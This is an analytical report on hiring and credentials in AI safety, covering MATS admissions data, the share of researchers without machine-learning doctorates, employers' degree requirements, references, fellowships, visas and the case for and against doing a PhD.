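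Some mentors also used a test of research taste, in which applicants assessed an imaginary research project. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 47 per cent of the 55 people with the top grade, 28 per cent of those with the second grade, 21 per cent with the third, and 12 per cent with the lowest. Test results were almost uncorrelated with application scores (0.03), so the two probably measured different things.

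An applicant's referees also predicted whether mentors would rank them. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers all 2,203 applicants, 250 of whom had a referee from an AI safety organisation. Mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of those 250, against 7.2 per cent of everyone else. This overstates the gap a little, because "everyone else" includes 412 people with no recorded referee, of whom mentors ranked only three. Excluding them raises the second figure to 8.9 per cent, so mentors still ranked applicants with a safety referee more than twice as often. They ranked 11.3 per cent of applicants with a referee from academic machine learning. Daniel, who has argued with many people in the field under his post, could easily find a safety referee, but Marta might not know anyone to ask.

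People who already know someone at a safety organisation have probably also done relevant work and understand what mentors want. Mentors may have responded to that, so the raw gap does not prove that they trusted those referees more.

### Did the markers predict how fellows performed?

These results all concern whom mentors chose, and a marker can influence that choice without predicting good research. The analysis can test whether markers predict mentors' later ratings for three earlier cohorts of fellows (7, 8 and 9), because their mentors rated them afterwards. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines CodeSignal's standard coding test, which all three cohorts took. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* considers the test together with education, experience and, for the two later cohorts, application reviewers' scores.

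| Cohort | Chance that a successful applicant had outscored an unsuccessful one on the coding test | Correlation between coding test and mentors' ratings | Share of the variation in ratings that application features explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 78% | +0.02 | 26% |

The first column of percentages would be 50 if the coding test had nothing to do with admission. The test clearly predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them. The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. MATS still set a coding assessment of three to five hours for some experimental applicants in the round that closed in September.

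MATS may have been right to keep one, because the ratings cover only people who got in. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 10 for coding and out of 10 for research ideas, and admits anyone with a total of at least 12. Someone with 4 for coding needs at least 8 for ideas, while someone with 9 for coding can get in with 3. Among the people admitted, weaker coders will tend to have better ideas, so mentors may rate them about as highly as the stronger coders. Coding could therefore matter a great deal among all applicants and still show no correlation with ratings among fellows.

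In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for commitment to the programme's mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), as would happen if MATS admitted some weaker coders because they cared more about safety. Each comparison also had only 57 to 71 fellows, so a modest benefit from coding skill could have gone undetected. For cohort 9, the margin of error includes correlations of up to about 0.25.

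The last column, by contrast, overstates how much the features explain, because a statistical model with several features will seem to explain something even if all of them are random noise. The model for cohort 7 had at least three features and 57 fellows, so noise alone would explain about 5 per cent of the variation on average, only slightly less than the 8 per cent reported. The models for cohorts 8 and 9 had at least seven features, which would explain about 11 and 13 per cent by chance, so the true figures are lower than the 34 and 26 per cent in the table. The commentary puts all three cohorts below 25 per cent, which contradicts the table but may be closer to the truth.

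Flaws in the application form do not explain all of the remainder, because mentors' ratings are imprecise. In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, mentors scored fellows separately on their skill in the subject, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment, but a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in those scores. Mentors also have different standards, and usually only a fellow's own mentor sees the work closely. If mentors' ratings depend on the rater as much as NeurIPS reviewers' scores do, about half the variation would be unpredictable even from a perfect application.

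MATS reviewers graded a research plan that each fellow wrote during the programme, and mentors rated many of the same fellows. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports only weak correlations between the grades and the mentors' ratings, of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 for the three cohorts. The grades' correlations with whether the fellow later published were all within 0.1 of zero. Planning research well is different from carrying it out well, so perfect agreement would be surprising, but anyone hiring from a cohort would want to know whether to rely on the grades or the ratings.

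Having a referee from a safety organisation helped applicants greatly in getting into MATS, but did little to predict how mentors rated them. In cohort 9, the only one with the necessary data, *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 for the 32 fellows with such a referee and 7.31 for the 54 without. Once the analysis controlled for application reviewers' scores, having such a referee added nothing to the prediction. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, about half a point below the others. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, and the second might again arise because MATS admitted people with different strengths for different reasons.

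The analysis sorts referees only by where they work, so it can't test the best argument for references, that a mentor learns most from a referee whose standards the mentor already knows. It treats a warm letter from a demanding colleague the same as one from someone who praises everybody.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly recruited some of MATS's summer 2026 fellows and set applicants a five-hour take-home test of research engineering. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a correlation of 0.05 (margin of error −0.17 to 0.26) between MATS's application score and the test result among the 87 applicants who finished. These applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so the result shows only that the score could not rank strong applicants by their test performance.

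Later publications are the closest measure of finished research in the data. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a model using application features gave a higher probability of publishing to a fellow who published than to one who didn't 72 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the cohort. But each model was tested on the same fellows used to build it, and cohort 8 had only 21 of them. A model with many features and few people can partly memorise who published. Publishing also takes time. Only 12 of the 87 fellows in cohort 9 had a recorded paper, because their fellowship had recently ended.

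### Karma

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether karma predicts what independent experts later think of a post. Toby Tremlett's claim that karma correlates with good taste may well be true, but he bases it on his experience of the EA Forum. LessWrong's annual review is a poor check on karma because largely the same users vote in both.

A better test would be fairly easy to run. Someone could take a few hundred alignment posts from 2021, both popular and ignored, remove the authors' names and scores, and ask specialists who had not read them to grade them for correctness and usefulness. Most posts that nobody upvoted are still on the site, so they would be easier to find than the papers NeurIPS rejected, 584 of which Cortes and Lawrence could not find. The specialists would recognise some famous posts, as prize committees do, and the value of a theoretical post might not be clear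 for ten years. But the study could at least show whether a post with 200 points tends to be better than one with 20, which at present is an assumption.

### Screening and ranking

Evidence from both communities suggests that judges are better at screening out weak candidates than at ranking strong ones. NeurIPS reviewers' scores predicted citations among rejected papers but hardly at all among accepted ones. At MATS, mentors rarely wanted the applicants with low scores, but little in the applications reliably predicted which fellows would do best. Fine distinctions within the top fifth of applicants are "largely guesswork", according to the analysis.

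The evidence is better for academic machine learning. Cortes and Lawrence followed rejected papers for seven years and found that those with lower scores tended to get fewer citations. MATS's data end when applicants are rejected. Mentors pass over applicants with low scores, but this shows only that two sets of judges agreed, perhaps because both like the same kind of CV, just as committees that accept papers with long reference lists would agree with each other. MATS could look up what the applicants it rejected have published since. It would have to allow for the help its fellows received, most easily by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed.

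## How many AI safety researchers lack a doctorate in machine learning?

The number is unknown because nobody has taken a census of the field. Partial counts suggest that most technical AI safety researchers have no doctorate in machine learning. But these counts come mainly from one fellowship, MATS, and one company, Anthropic, and they rarely include the subject of a doctorate.

Surveys of AI safety researchers have told us little about their degrees. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reported the age, sex, politics and personality of about 125 alignment researchers recruited through LessWrong, but not their education. MATS surveyed 123 of its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and reported their employers and publications, but not their degrees. Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, lists academic background among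 the questions that others could study with his data. A census would not be a huge job, since *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field's technical staff at the equivalent of 604 full-time people.

A survey of AI professionals, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), can't answer the question either. Its author invited only people with a peer-reviewed paper or at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role, and found most of them through NeurIPS papers. About one in ten replied. Someone like Daniel, who has no papers, could easily have been left out.

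### Three groups that people run together

Some safety researchers never started a doctorate. Some finished one in another subject, such as physics or philosophy. Others are still doctoral students or left their program before finishing.

In a hypothetical safety team of ten, one member has a doctorate in machine learning, three have doctorates in physics, two left machine learning PhDs before finishing, and four never began a PhD. Someone could truthfully report that 60 per cent of the team have no doctorate, that 90 per cent have no doctorate in machine learning, or that 60 per cent have done doctoral study. A critic of the field would probably cite the 90 per cent figure, and a defender the share who have done doctoral study.

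It is also hard to tell from a degree title whether a doctorate was in machine learning, since most people who write a thesis on the subject receive a degree in computer science, statistics or engineering. Ramana Kumar, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety both have PhDs in computer science, but Hendrycks's was on deep learning, while Kumar's was on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software behaves as intended.

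### What the MATS figures show

Fellowships have some of the best records because they usually ask applicants about their education. MATS has published figures for several groups.

| Group | People | Had finished a PhD | Were still studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows, summer 2023 | 60 | 13% | 30%, a third of them for a PhD |
| Fellows, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 10% | 48%, for any degree |
| Alumni of the first four programmes, surveyed in 2024 | 72 | 20% | Not given |

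In the summary of their review of the summer 2023 MATS programme, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report that 13 per cent of fellows had a PhD and 10 per cent were in a PhD programme. Later they combine these into 23 per cent who had a PhD or were working on one. The combined figure is correct, but a reader who sees only that could think almost twice as many fellows had a doctorate as really did. For the following winter, MATS reported an even broader category, with 48 per cent studying for a bachelor's degree, a master's degree or a PhD.

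The alumni survey is most likely to be useful to people outside MATS, because it covers people after the fellowship. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40 per cent of respondents, a master's for 40 per cent and a PhD for 20 per cent. At least 80 per cent therefore had no finished doctorate in machine learning, and the share would be higher if some of the PhDs were in other fields, as is probable.

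However, only 46 per cent of the alumni replied. About 14 of the 72 respondents had a PhD, and about 85 people didn't answer. The share among all alumni would be 9 per cent if none of those 85 had a PhD and 63 per cent if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but MATS couldn't tell from the replies whether people with doctorates were more or less inclined to answer.

Some of the 80 per cent were also on their way to a doctorate, or had been. One respondent had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London and hoped to turn an idea from the fellowship into a thesis project. Another was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford. A third planned to pause a PhD "for the foreseeable future" and was about to join Anthropic to work on "model organisms", AI models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. A count of highest degrees groups all three with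 people who never considered a doctorate.

MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme, enough to affect the total in such a small field. But it mainly takes people near the start of their careers in safety, and an established researcher with a machine learning doctorate can go straight to a laboratory or university post. The MATS figures therefore probably overstate how many people in the whole field lack a doctorate.

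### Who applies

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the education of everyone who completed an application to its last five cohorts, from cohort 6 (summer 2024) to cohort 10 (summer 2026).

| Cohort | Applicants | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
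| 8 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

From cohort 6 to cohort 9, the share of bachelor's degrees among applicants fell from 44 to 35 per cent, and the share of doctorates rose from 20 to 28 per cent. The written commentary claims the opposite, that applicants are becoming less formally qualified.

The drop to 8 per cent in cohort 10 is hard to believe. It would mean that the number of doctoral-level applicants halved, from about 360 to about 180, while total applicants rose by 70 per cent. The percentages for that cohort add up to only 75 because the analysis left education blank for the other quarter of applicants. If all of them were at doctoral level, the share would be 33 per cent. If they resembled the rest of the cohort, it would be about 11 per cent. A change in the application form could explain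 the blanks, but whatever the reason, the table can't show whether the doctoral share rose or fell in 2026.

In the earlier rows, "doctoral" may include current PhD students, because the table has no separate row for people who were still studying. The table also doesn't give the subject of the degrees, and the people counted are applicants, most of whom MATS turned down.

### Counts at single organisations

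Anthropic tells job seekers in *Shape how AI meets the world* that about half its technical staff have PhDs, that about half had no machine learning experience before they joined, and that plenty of its staff never went to college. Anyone with a machine learning doctorate has earlier machine learning experience, so at least about half the technical staff lack one. If PhDs and earlier experience were unrelated, a quarter of the technical staff would have both, and at least three-quarters would lack a machine learning doctorate. The two are probably related, since a machine learning doctorate provides both, so the true share may be below three-quarters. These figures cover everyone who builds Anthropic's models and products, and the safety teams may differ.

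In about 2022, Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety work, published career interviews with eleven safety researchers. In the comments, an Anthropic employee described a survey of 24 of the company's technical staff. Twelve had PhDs, nine of them in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None had a PhD in machine learning, though the company had hired two people with one by the time of the comment. Among the twelve without a PhD, computer science graduates were the largest group, and one person had only a high-school equivalency certificate. The employee warned that Anthropic was unusual and might not represent the wider field.

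Of the eleven researchers Nonlinear interviewed, three had left PhD programmes, and almost all the rest had a PhD or were working on one. Nonlinear said that its sample wasn't random. A commenter who doubted that so much of the field had doctoral training looked up research staff on organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and found that one of eight at Redwood Research, five of eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half of those at the Alignment Research Center had started a PhD, though some had not finished. The commenter thought these organisations might have unusually few people with doctoral training.

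These counts are now out of date. The organisations were so small that one or two hires could change the percentages a lot, and Anthropic alone has since grown many times over. The counts still show the risk of small samples, because people discussing the same field at the same time could conclude that an eighth of researchers had doctoral training or that nearly all did, depending on whom they counted.

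### The comparison with academic machine learning

University departments almost always require a PhD for a professorship in machine learning, whereas 80 per cent of MATS alumni had no doctorate. Part of this gap is due to age rather than different standards. Most of the researchers who responded to Berg and colleagues were under 30, and someone who starts a PhD at 22 and takes five or six years finishes at 27 or 28.

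A MATS fellow is at about the same stage as a PhD student, who has no doctorate yet. Academic machine learning also includes company researchers and engineers, some of whom have only a bachelor's or master's degree, and NeurIPS doesn't ask authors for their qualifications. If someone counted all NeurIPS authors, including students, a large share would lack a doctorate too.

The difference is clearer among senior people. John Wentworth worked as a data scientist for five years after college and then became an independent alignment researcher. According to Rocket and colleagues, he was a MATS mentor in summer 2023, a role much like that of a PhD supervisor. A university would very rarely let someone without a doctorate supervise PhD students. But nobody has published a count of degrees among the safety field's mentors and research leads, the group to compare with professors.

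### How people get in

Many people come to AI safety from software engineering or teach themselves machine learning. Rocket and colleagues asked the summer 2023 MATS fellows what they would have done that summer without the program, and allowed more than one answer. Forty-one per cent said they might have worked at a technology company, 46 per cent that they might have studied on their own, and 50 per cent that they might have done independent research. Self-taught engineers have found jobs at Redwood, Anthropic and OpenAI.

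Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped establish interpretability as a research field, is probably the best-known AI safety researcher without an undergraduate degree. He talked about working at leading AI laboratories without one on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2021.

Wentworth followed a less common path. While working as a data scientist, he became interested in the theory of agency, or what it means for something to have goals and act on them. In 2018 he left his job at a start-up, attended a summer fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and won a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund, to work on alignment independently. That research needs little computing power, so it is easier to do without an employer.

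Many of the researchers with doctorates in subjects other than machine learning studied physics or mathematics. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, did a PhD in physics at the University of Queensland before doing independent alignment research. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has a doctorate in mathematics and worked for the trading firm Jane Street before joining OpenAI. One of the summer 2023 fellows would otherwise have spent the summer on a pure mathematics thesis.

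Philosophers usually come to the field through questions about what an AI system should value and how it should behave. Joe Carlsmith, who has a doctorate in philosophy, said he moved to Anthropic partly for the chance to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. He considers this both a technical and a philosophical problem, and thought his background suited him to it.

Leaving a PhD is common enough that Nonlinear repeats a joke that dropping out is the real qualification for AI safety work. William Saunders took a master's degree that had little to do with safety, spent a year and a half at Google, and went through two safety programmes before starting a PhD in machine learning. He left before writing a thesis, joined the research non-profit Ought to work on alignment, and later moved to OpenAI's alignment team. He would not appear in a count of doctorates, despite his considerable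 training in machine learning. Some safety researchers worry that a PhD takes too long, gives little feedback on whether the work helps with alignment, and rewards less relevant projects.

Others entered AI safety through a PhD. Alex Turner was already doing one in artificial intelligence when he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and he changed his research topic and supervisor to work on safety. Hendrycks decided earlier, choosing AI over a career in quantitative trading as a first-year undergraduate. He went on to a PhD at Berkeley, which he has since finished. Most of the safety community was then studying reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, but Hendrycks chose to work on deep learning more broadly and on ways to measure how reliable its systems are.

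## Does a missing doctorate matter when AI safety organisations hire?

Most AI safety employers will consider people without doctorates for technical jobs. They still need a reason to trust an applicant, and they give the most weight to a recommendation from someone whose judgement they already know. Marta may find that harder to get than Daniel, despite her doctorate and dozen conference papers. A doctorate matters more for leading research at some companies, and for anyone who has to deal with universities, public funders or immigration officers.

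### What employers ask for

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do safety research for four months under the company's researchers. Anthropic tells applicants that they "don't need a PhD, prior ML experience, or published papers", and past fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. For permanent jobs, Anthropic advises people to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé, so Daniel could open his with his LessWrong post. Full-time staff do need at least a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience, according to a copy of one advert from April 2026.

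Google DeepMind's requirements are more formal, and they differ between engineers and scientists. The table compares one advert for engineers, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), with two for scientists: *Research Scientist, Language, DeepMind* (2026), which is not a safety post, and *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, which a jobs site copied in June 2026.

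| Post | Minimum education | Other minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research engineer | Bachelor's degree in computing, or equivalent practical experience | Three years in software or machine learning; work with research teams |
| Research scientist, language | PhD, or equivalent practical experience | At least one paper submitted to a conference, journal or public repository |
| Senior safety scientist | PhD, or equivalent practical experience | Six years in machine learning; at least one published paper |

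The paper requirement for the language scientist is fairly easy to meet, because an unreviewed preprint in a public repository is enough. The phrase "or equivalent practical experience" is harder to interpret. In an online discussion some time ago, a DeepMind safety researcher conceded that the company basically did not hire scientists without PhDs, regardless of the wording. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that it didn't expect engineers to have a PhD, and that scientists could show comparable research skill instead of having one. The company hasn't published how many scientists without PhDs it has hired, so outsiders can't tell how far its practice has changed.

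Google DeepMind's safety team doesn't mention doctorates in its 2026 hiring post. It wants people who believe advanced AI may come soon and could be catastrophic, who start things without being told to, and who work well in a team. Applicants send a CV, and the team strongly encourages them to add a short note in "simple blunt language", which a member of staff reads. Those who pass have a short interview for which practice doesn't help much, and a fairly small number go on to about four more interviews. Candidates can use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects most candidates who don't use them to fail.

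An interview like that tests what people can do now, wherever they learned it. But applicants first have to reach it with a CV and a note, and the team admits that it can't easily judge commitment from a CV. It tells people without job experience on extreme risks to explain why they want to move into the field. Marta would need to write that explanation carefully, since her dozen papers may not show her reasons.

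### Who gets to lead a project

Companies that distinguish scientists from engineers usually expect scientists to choose the question and design the experiments, and engineers to build the software and make the experiments run. At such companies, someone without a doctorate might get an engineering job fairly easily but then find it hard to direct any research.

One participant in the online discussion knew engineers at DeepMind who had found it difficult to lead projects because of their title. The same person knew someone without a PhD who had left Google Brain, partly because it was restrictive, and then led a team at OpenAI or Anthropic. The DeepMind researcher replied that two engineers were leading safety projects there at the time. The researcher thought that people with PhDs led more often because they tended to be better at it, and that a company that gave everybody the same title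 would end up with much the same leaders.

Both accounts could be true. If a title decides who gets an early chance to lead, those people will improve, and a fair-minded manager comparing the two groups five years later will prefer the scientists. Employers in Spence's model fall into a similar trap when they never hire anyone without the qualification. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024), a post that mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, says that most research leads at industry laboratories seem to have PhDs, which fits either explanation.

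The distinction between research scientists and research engineers has since weakened. Engineers do a lot of research at Anthropic, which says that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author, though a first author hasn't necessarily chosen the research question. Google DeepMind's safety team now thinks of its posts as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards science and others towards engineering. In its advertisement for *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, Google DeepMind expects everyone to be strong in both and treats a PhD as one example of the research experience it wants. However, Google still recruits under both titles, with different degree requirements.

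The heads of interpretability at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no graduate degrees, according to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctorate in technical AI safety. Both entered interpretability when the field was tiny, so their careers may be a poor guide for someone joining a crowded team today.

### What hiring managers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from laboratories, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. Their main complaint was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well, so an organisation with plenty of money may still be unable to take on more staff.

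This shortage makes employers extremely selective. If a team leader has time for three juniors and one of them needs constant help, the other two get less, and the leader's own research suffers. Turning away a strong applicant does much less harm, because there are usually others. The leader therefore looks for evidence that weak candidates seldom have, even if many good ones lack it too.

The interviewees valued having worked with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, above credentials, interviews and even publications. They had little use for ordinary academic letters, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

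The value of a reference depends heavily on who wrote it. Suppose one applicant in ten is strong. If a generous professor praises 90 per cent of strong students and 80 per cent of the rest, a student he praises has an 11 per cent chance of being strong, barely above the original 10 per cent. If a stricter referee praises 60 per cent of strong students and 10 per cent of the rest, the chance rises to 40 per cent. The two letters may use the same words, so only a reader who knows the referees can tell which is stronger evidence. This is why people in the field speak of calibrated references.

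Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, and he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. MATS also has an interest in the result, because it runs the kind of programme that the interviewees praised, and the report ends by inviting donations. The interviews show which evidence managers trust, but not whether that evidence leads them to the best researchers. MATS's admissions data don't show this either, because they recorded only where referees worked.

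References and fellowships count for less in some jobs. Frontier companies hire people to build safety research into their products. A change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests, for example, must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly fill these posts with their own engineers, who know their systems and have years of industry experience. A few large organisations had supervisors available, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them hiring.

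### Fellowships as long trials

A fellowship lets someone unknown in the field earn a credible reference. In Anthropic's programme, mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. Fellows have shown, for example, that a model with a preference for owls can pass it to another model through lists of numbers alone, provided both started from the same base model.

Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025, that over 65 per cent have published work from it, and that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on safety. The hiring rate doesn't show how much difference the fellowship made, because Anthropic had already selected the fellows from a larger pool and might have hired some of them anyway.

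The publication figure used to be higher. In a March 2026 advert, Anthropic wrote that over 80 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a page for its graduate students, attributes the same figure to a single earlier cohort. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the quality of fellows has fallen.

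The fellowship is an expensive way to assess people. Fellows in the United States receive $3,850 a week, or roughly $65,000 over four months, and a computing budget of about $15,000 a month, or another $60,000. At a hiring rate of 35 per cent, Anthropic spends around $360,000 on fellows for each one it hires, before counting the mentors' time. It also gets research for the money, and a bad permanent hire could easily cost it more.

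Teichman's interviewees said that three-month fellowships were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. The distinction may be harder to make when mentors propose the projects, because fellows have less chance to show that they can find a good one. Some organisations wanted longer trials. Others suggested trials of about four weeks, which they thought would let them screen four or five times as many people, though the trials would produce much less research.

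Fellowships have also become hard to get into. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on the field's hiring problems, reports that many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. A rejection is weak evidence about an applicant's ability. According to the paper, reviewers with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well.

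The same review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026, more than three times the whole field's technical staff in 2025. Some fellows will go back to their studies, and the field is growing, but unless it grows extremely fast, many fellows won't find jobs in it.

### When contacts replace the degree

Employers who rely on people they know are likely to miss good candidates whom nobody they know has worked with. *Building a high talent density organization*, which describes how the French AI risk management non-profit SaferAI looks for staff, recommends asking well-connected people for names, preferably on a call or over coffee, because people don't stop to think when they answer an email. It suggests asking who is best at a particular skill, such as finding the important questions in risk modelling, and keeping a database of people to approach later.

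This is a sensible way to find good people, and it probably works better than waiting for applications. But Marta will be in that database only if someone at SaferAI, or someone they talk to, knows her work. One career-advice writer guesses that 30 to 50 per cent of paid roles in the field never go through an ordinary open hiring round, though nobody has measured the share. Personal connections were also the most common way into non-research jobs at several organisations, according to interviews with people who run operations and hiring there.

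AI has probably made it harder for applicants the employer doesn't know. People can now produce a fluent application in minutes, so good writing no longer shows that an applicant thinks clearly or cares much about the job. Employers who learn nothing from an application fall back on references. Anthropic doesn't give feedback on résumés or interviews, and it generally asks rejected applicants to wait 12 months before reapplying. An unknown applicant who is rejected may therefore not find out what was missing.

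Fellowships only partly solve this. Anthropic begins its selection of fellows with an application and a reference check, so a newcomer still needs someone to vouch for them. Fellows must also already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and must live in that country during the programme. Anthropic sponsors visas for eligible permanent jobs, but a talented person in Nairobi without the right to work in one of those countries can't use the fellowship to get such a job.

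Academia has this problem too, because PhD admissions depend heavily on letters. The safety community also has some ways in that don't require an introduction. The DeepMind researcher recalled that a blog post by Matthew Rahtz was easily good enough to get him an interview for an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and took him most of the way to an offer. Google DeepMind's safety team told applicants in 2025 that it did not expect them to have read hundreds of alignment posts, or even to know all the terms. It wanted to see how they reasoned about a confusing question.

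Teichman's interviewees proposed that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help most if employers could also see how each mentor had rated earlier fellows and how those fellows had turned out. Otherwise, an employer who doesn't know the mentor can't tell whether they rate most fellows "excellent" or only a few.

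### Where academic markers are still required

Professors, who nearly always need a doctorate, have the authority to supervise PhD students and sign off their work. Safety researchers at companies can do most of the teaching without that authority. In the year to February 2025, about ten members of Google DeepMind's safety team supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Those researchers still need a university if they want a degree for their work.

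Some public grants are also closed to people without doctorates. The US National Science Foundation's CAREER award, its main grant for new professors, requires a doctorate and normally a tenure-track post. Eligibility for the European Research Council's Starting Grants depends on the number of years since the applicant's PhD. Public funders often pay institutions instead of individuals, so an independent researcher has to find a university or research institute willing to apply. Private donors to AI safety are more flexible, and several well-known independent researchers began with grants from them.

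Government employers tend to care more about formal qualifications than small organisations do. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that some government posts require a policy or law degree, and others require citizenship or a security clearance. A missing doctorate in machine learning may not matter for these jobs, but a well-known forum post does not make up for lacking a required degree.

Visa rules can be the strictest test, because they apply even when an employer such as Anthropic is willing to hire someone without a degree. The H-1B, the usual American work visa for skilled staff, requires a bachelor's degree or its equivalent in a relevant subject. Three years of specialised work can stand in for each missing year of college, so someone who never went to college generally needs twelve years of such work.

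The O-1A visa, for people with extraordinary ability in science, business and some other fields, requires no degree. An applicant without a major international award such as a Nobel Prize has to meet at least three of eight criteria. These are:

- lesser national or international prizes;
- membership of associations that demand outstanding achievement;
- published material about the applicant's work;
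- judging the work of others;
- original contributions of major significance;
- scholarly articles;
- an essential role at a distinguished organisation;
- high pay.

Officials then consider the evidence as a whole, so meeting three criteria doesn't guarantee a visa. Marta meets one with her papers and another with her reviewing for NeurIPS, which counts as judging, so she needs one more. Daniel's laboratory salary may meet the criterion for high pay, and his role there may count as essential. His post probably doesn't count as a scholarly article, because it did not appear in a professional journal or at a conference. He could argue that it was a contribution of major significance, but he would have to prove that to an official unfamiliar with LessWrong. A conference paper and a few reviews would make his case much easier. A safety researcher may therefore have good reason to send a preprint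 to ICML even if all their colleagues have read it.

Applicants for the EB-1A, the American green card for extraordinary ability, must also meet three criteria from a similar list of ten. In Britain, the ordinary Skilled Worker visa depends on the level and pay of the job, not on whether the applicant has a degree. The Global Talent visa gives more weight to academic standing, since most applicants need endorsement from an approved body such as the Royal Society.

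### Should newcomers do a PhD?

Gleave and colleagues argue that a PhD should be the default for people who want to become research leads, though they don't recommend one for most jobs in the field. Research leads, in their sense, generate research ideas, decide which are worth pursuing and work out how to respond to the results. An experienced adviser may see in a meeting that an idea is bad, while someone working alone might spend six months finding out, so a student who proposes an idea every week learns from many more attempts. Gleave and colleagues think engineers at a company learn more quickly how to run experiments, but that companies often set research directions from above and give them little practice in choosing their own.

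80,000 Hours also distinguishes between leading research and engineering. Its *AI safety technical research career review* suggests that a machine learning PhD at one of the top ten departments puts someone on track to lead research, while a strong software engineer could apply for jobs straight away.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* takes the opposite view of how fast students learn. It argues that projects take months, that a student may meet their supervisor once a week, and that the supervisor may not know the student's topic well. People in companies and non-profits usually have a team around them. Gleave and his co-authors mainly compare having a good adviser with working alone, while its author compares having an ordinary adviser with having a good job. Both comparisons are probably right, so the decision depends a lot on which adviser and which job a person can get.

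The critic also argues that academics often pick publishable problems over important ones, and that they lack the computing power and access to study the newest models. Gleave and his co-authors partly agree. They write that a PhD does little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety, and they advise students to spend time with safety researchers elsewhere. Both sides also warn that PhD students often have poor mental health.

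A commenter on the pro-PhD post objected more harshly that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and that some give students an incentive to commit fraud. The commenter concluded that without an honest and capable adviser, almost any other job would be better preparation. A defender answered that even students with mediocre advisers learn to compare a method with a baseline, repeat an experiment with different random starting points, and report the uncertainty of the result. The defender often found these practices missing from safety research by people who had neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring. This is one person's impression, but anyone could check it by comparing a sample of papers.

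The other main disagreement is about time. Gleave and his co-authors estimate that someone needs about five years to become a research lead, so they think the path looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years and much better if it is ten years away. In a simple model, a lead contributes *r* times as much a year as an ordinary researcher, and the work remains useful for *T* years from now. Training first is better if *r*(*T* − 5) is greater than *T*, so a lead has to contribute more than 2 times as much as an ordinary researcher if *T* is 10, 3.5 times if it is 7, and 6 times if it is 6. The model ignores useful research that students do during the PhD, which would favour training, and the possibility of learning to lead on the job, which would favour starting work.

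*Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (Alex Lawsen, 2023) argues that personal fit matters more than AI timelines, and that many people should not do a PhD however long they have. Lawsen also thinks it is a mistake to start one before checking whether it is possible to go straight into the work.

Teichman's interviews make it harder to decide whether to do a PhD. Interviewees expected that within two to five years AI would reduce the demand for junior people who carry out experiments and raise the demand for people with research taste and ideas of their own. A PhD is supposed to teach that skill, but a student who starts in autumn 2027 and takes five years will finish in 2032, after that period has passed.

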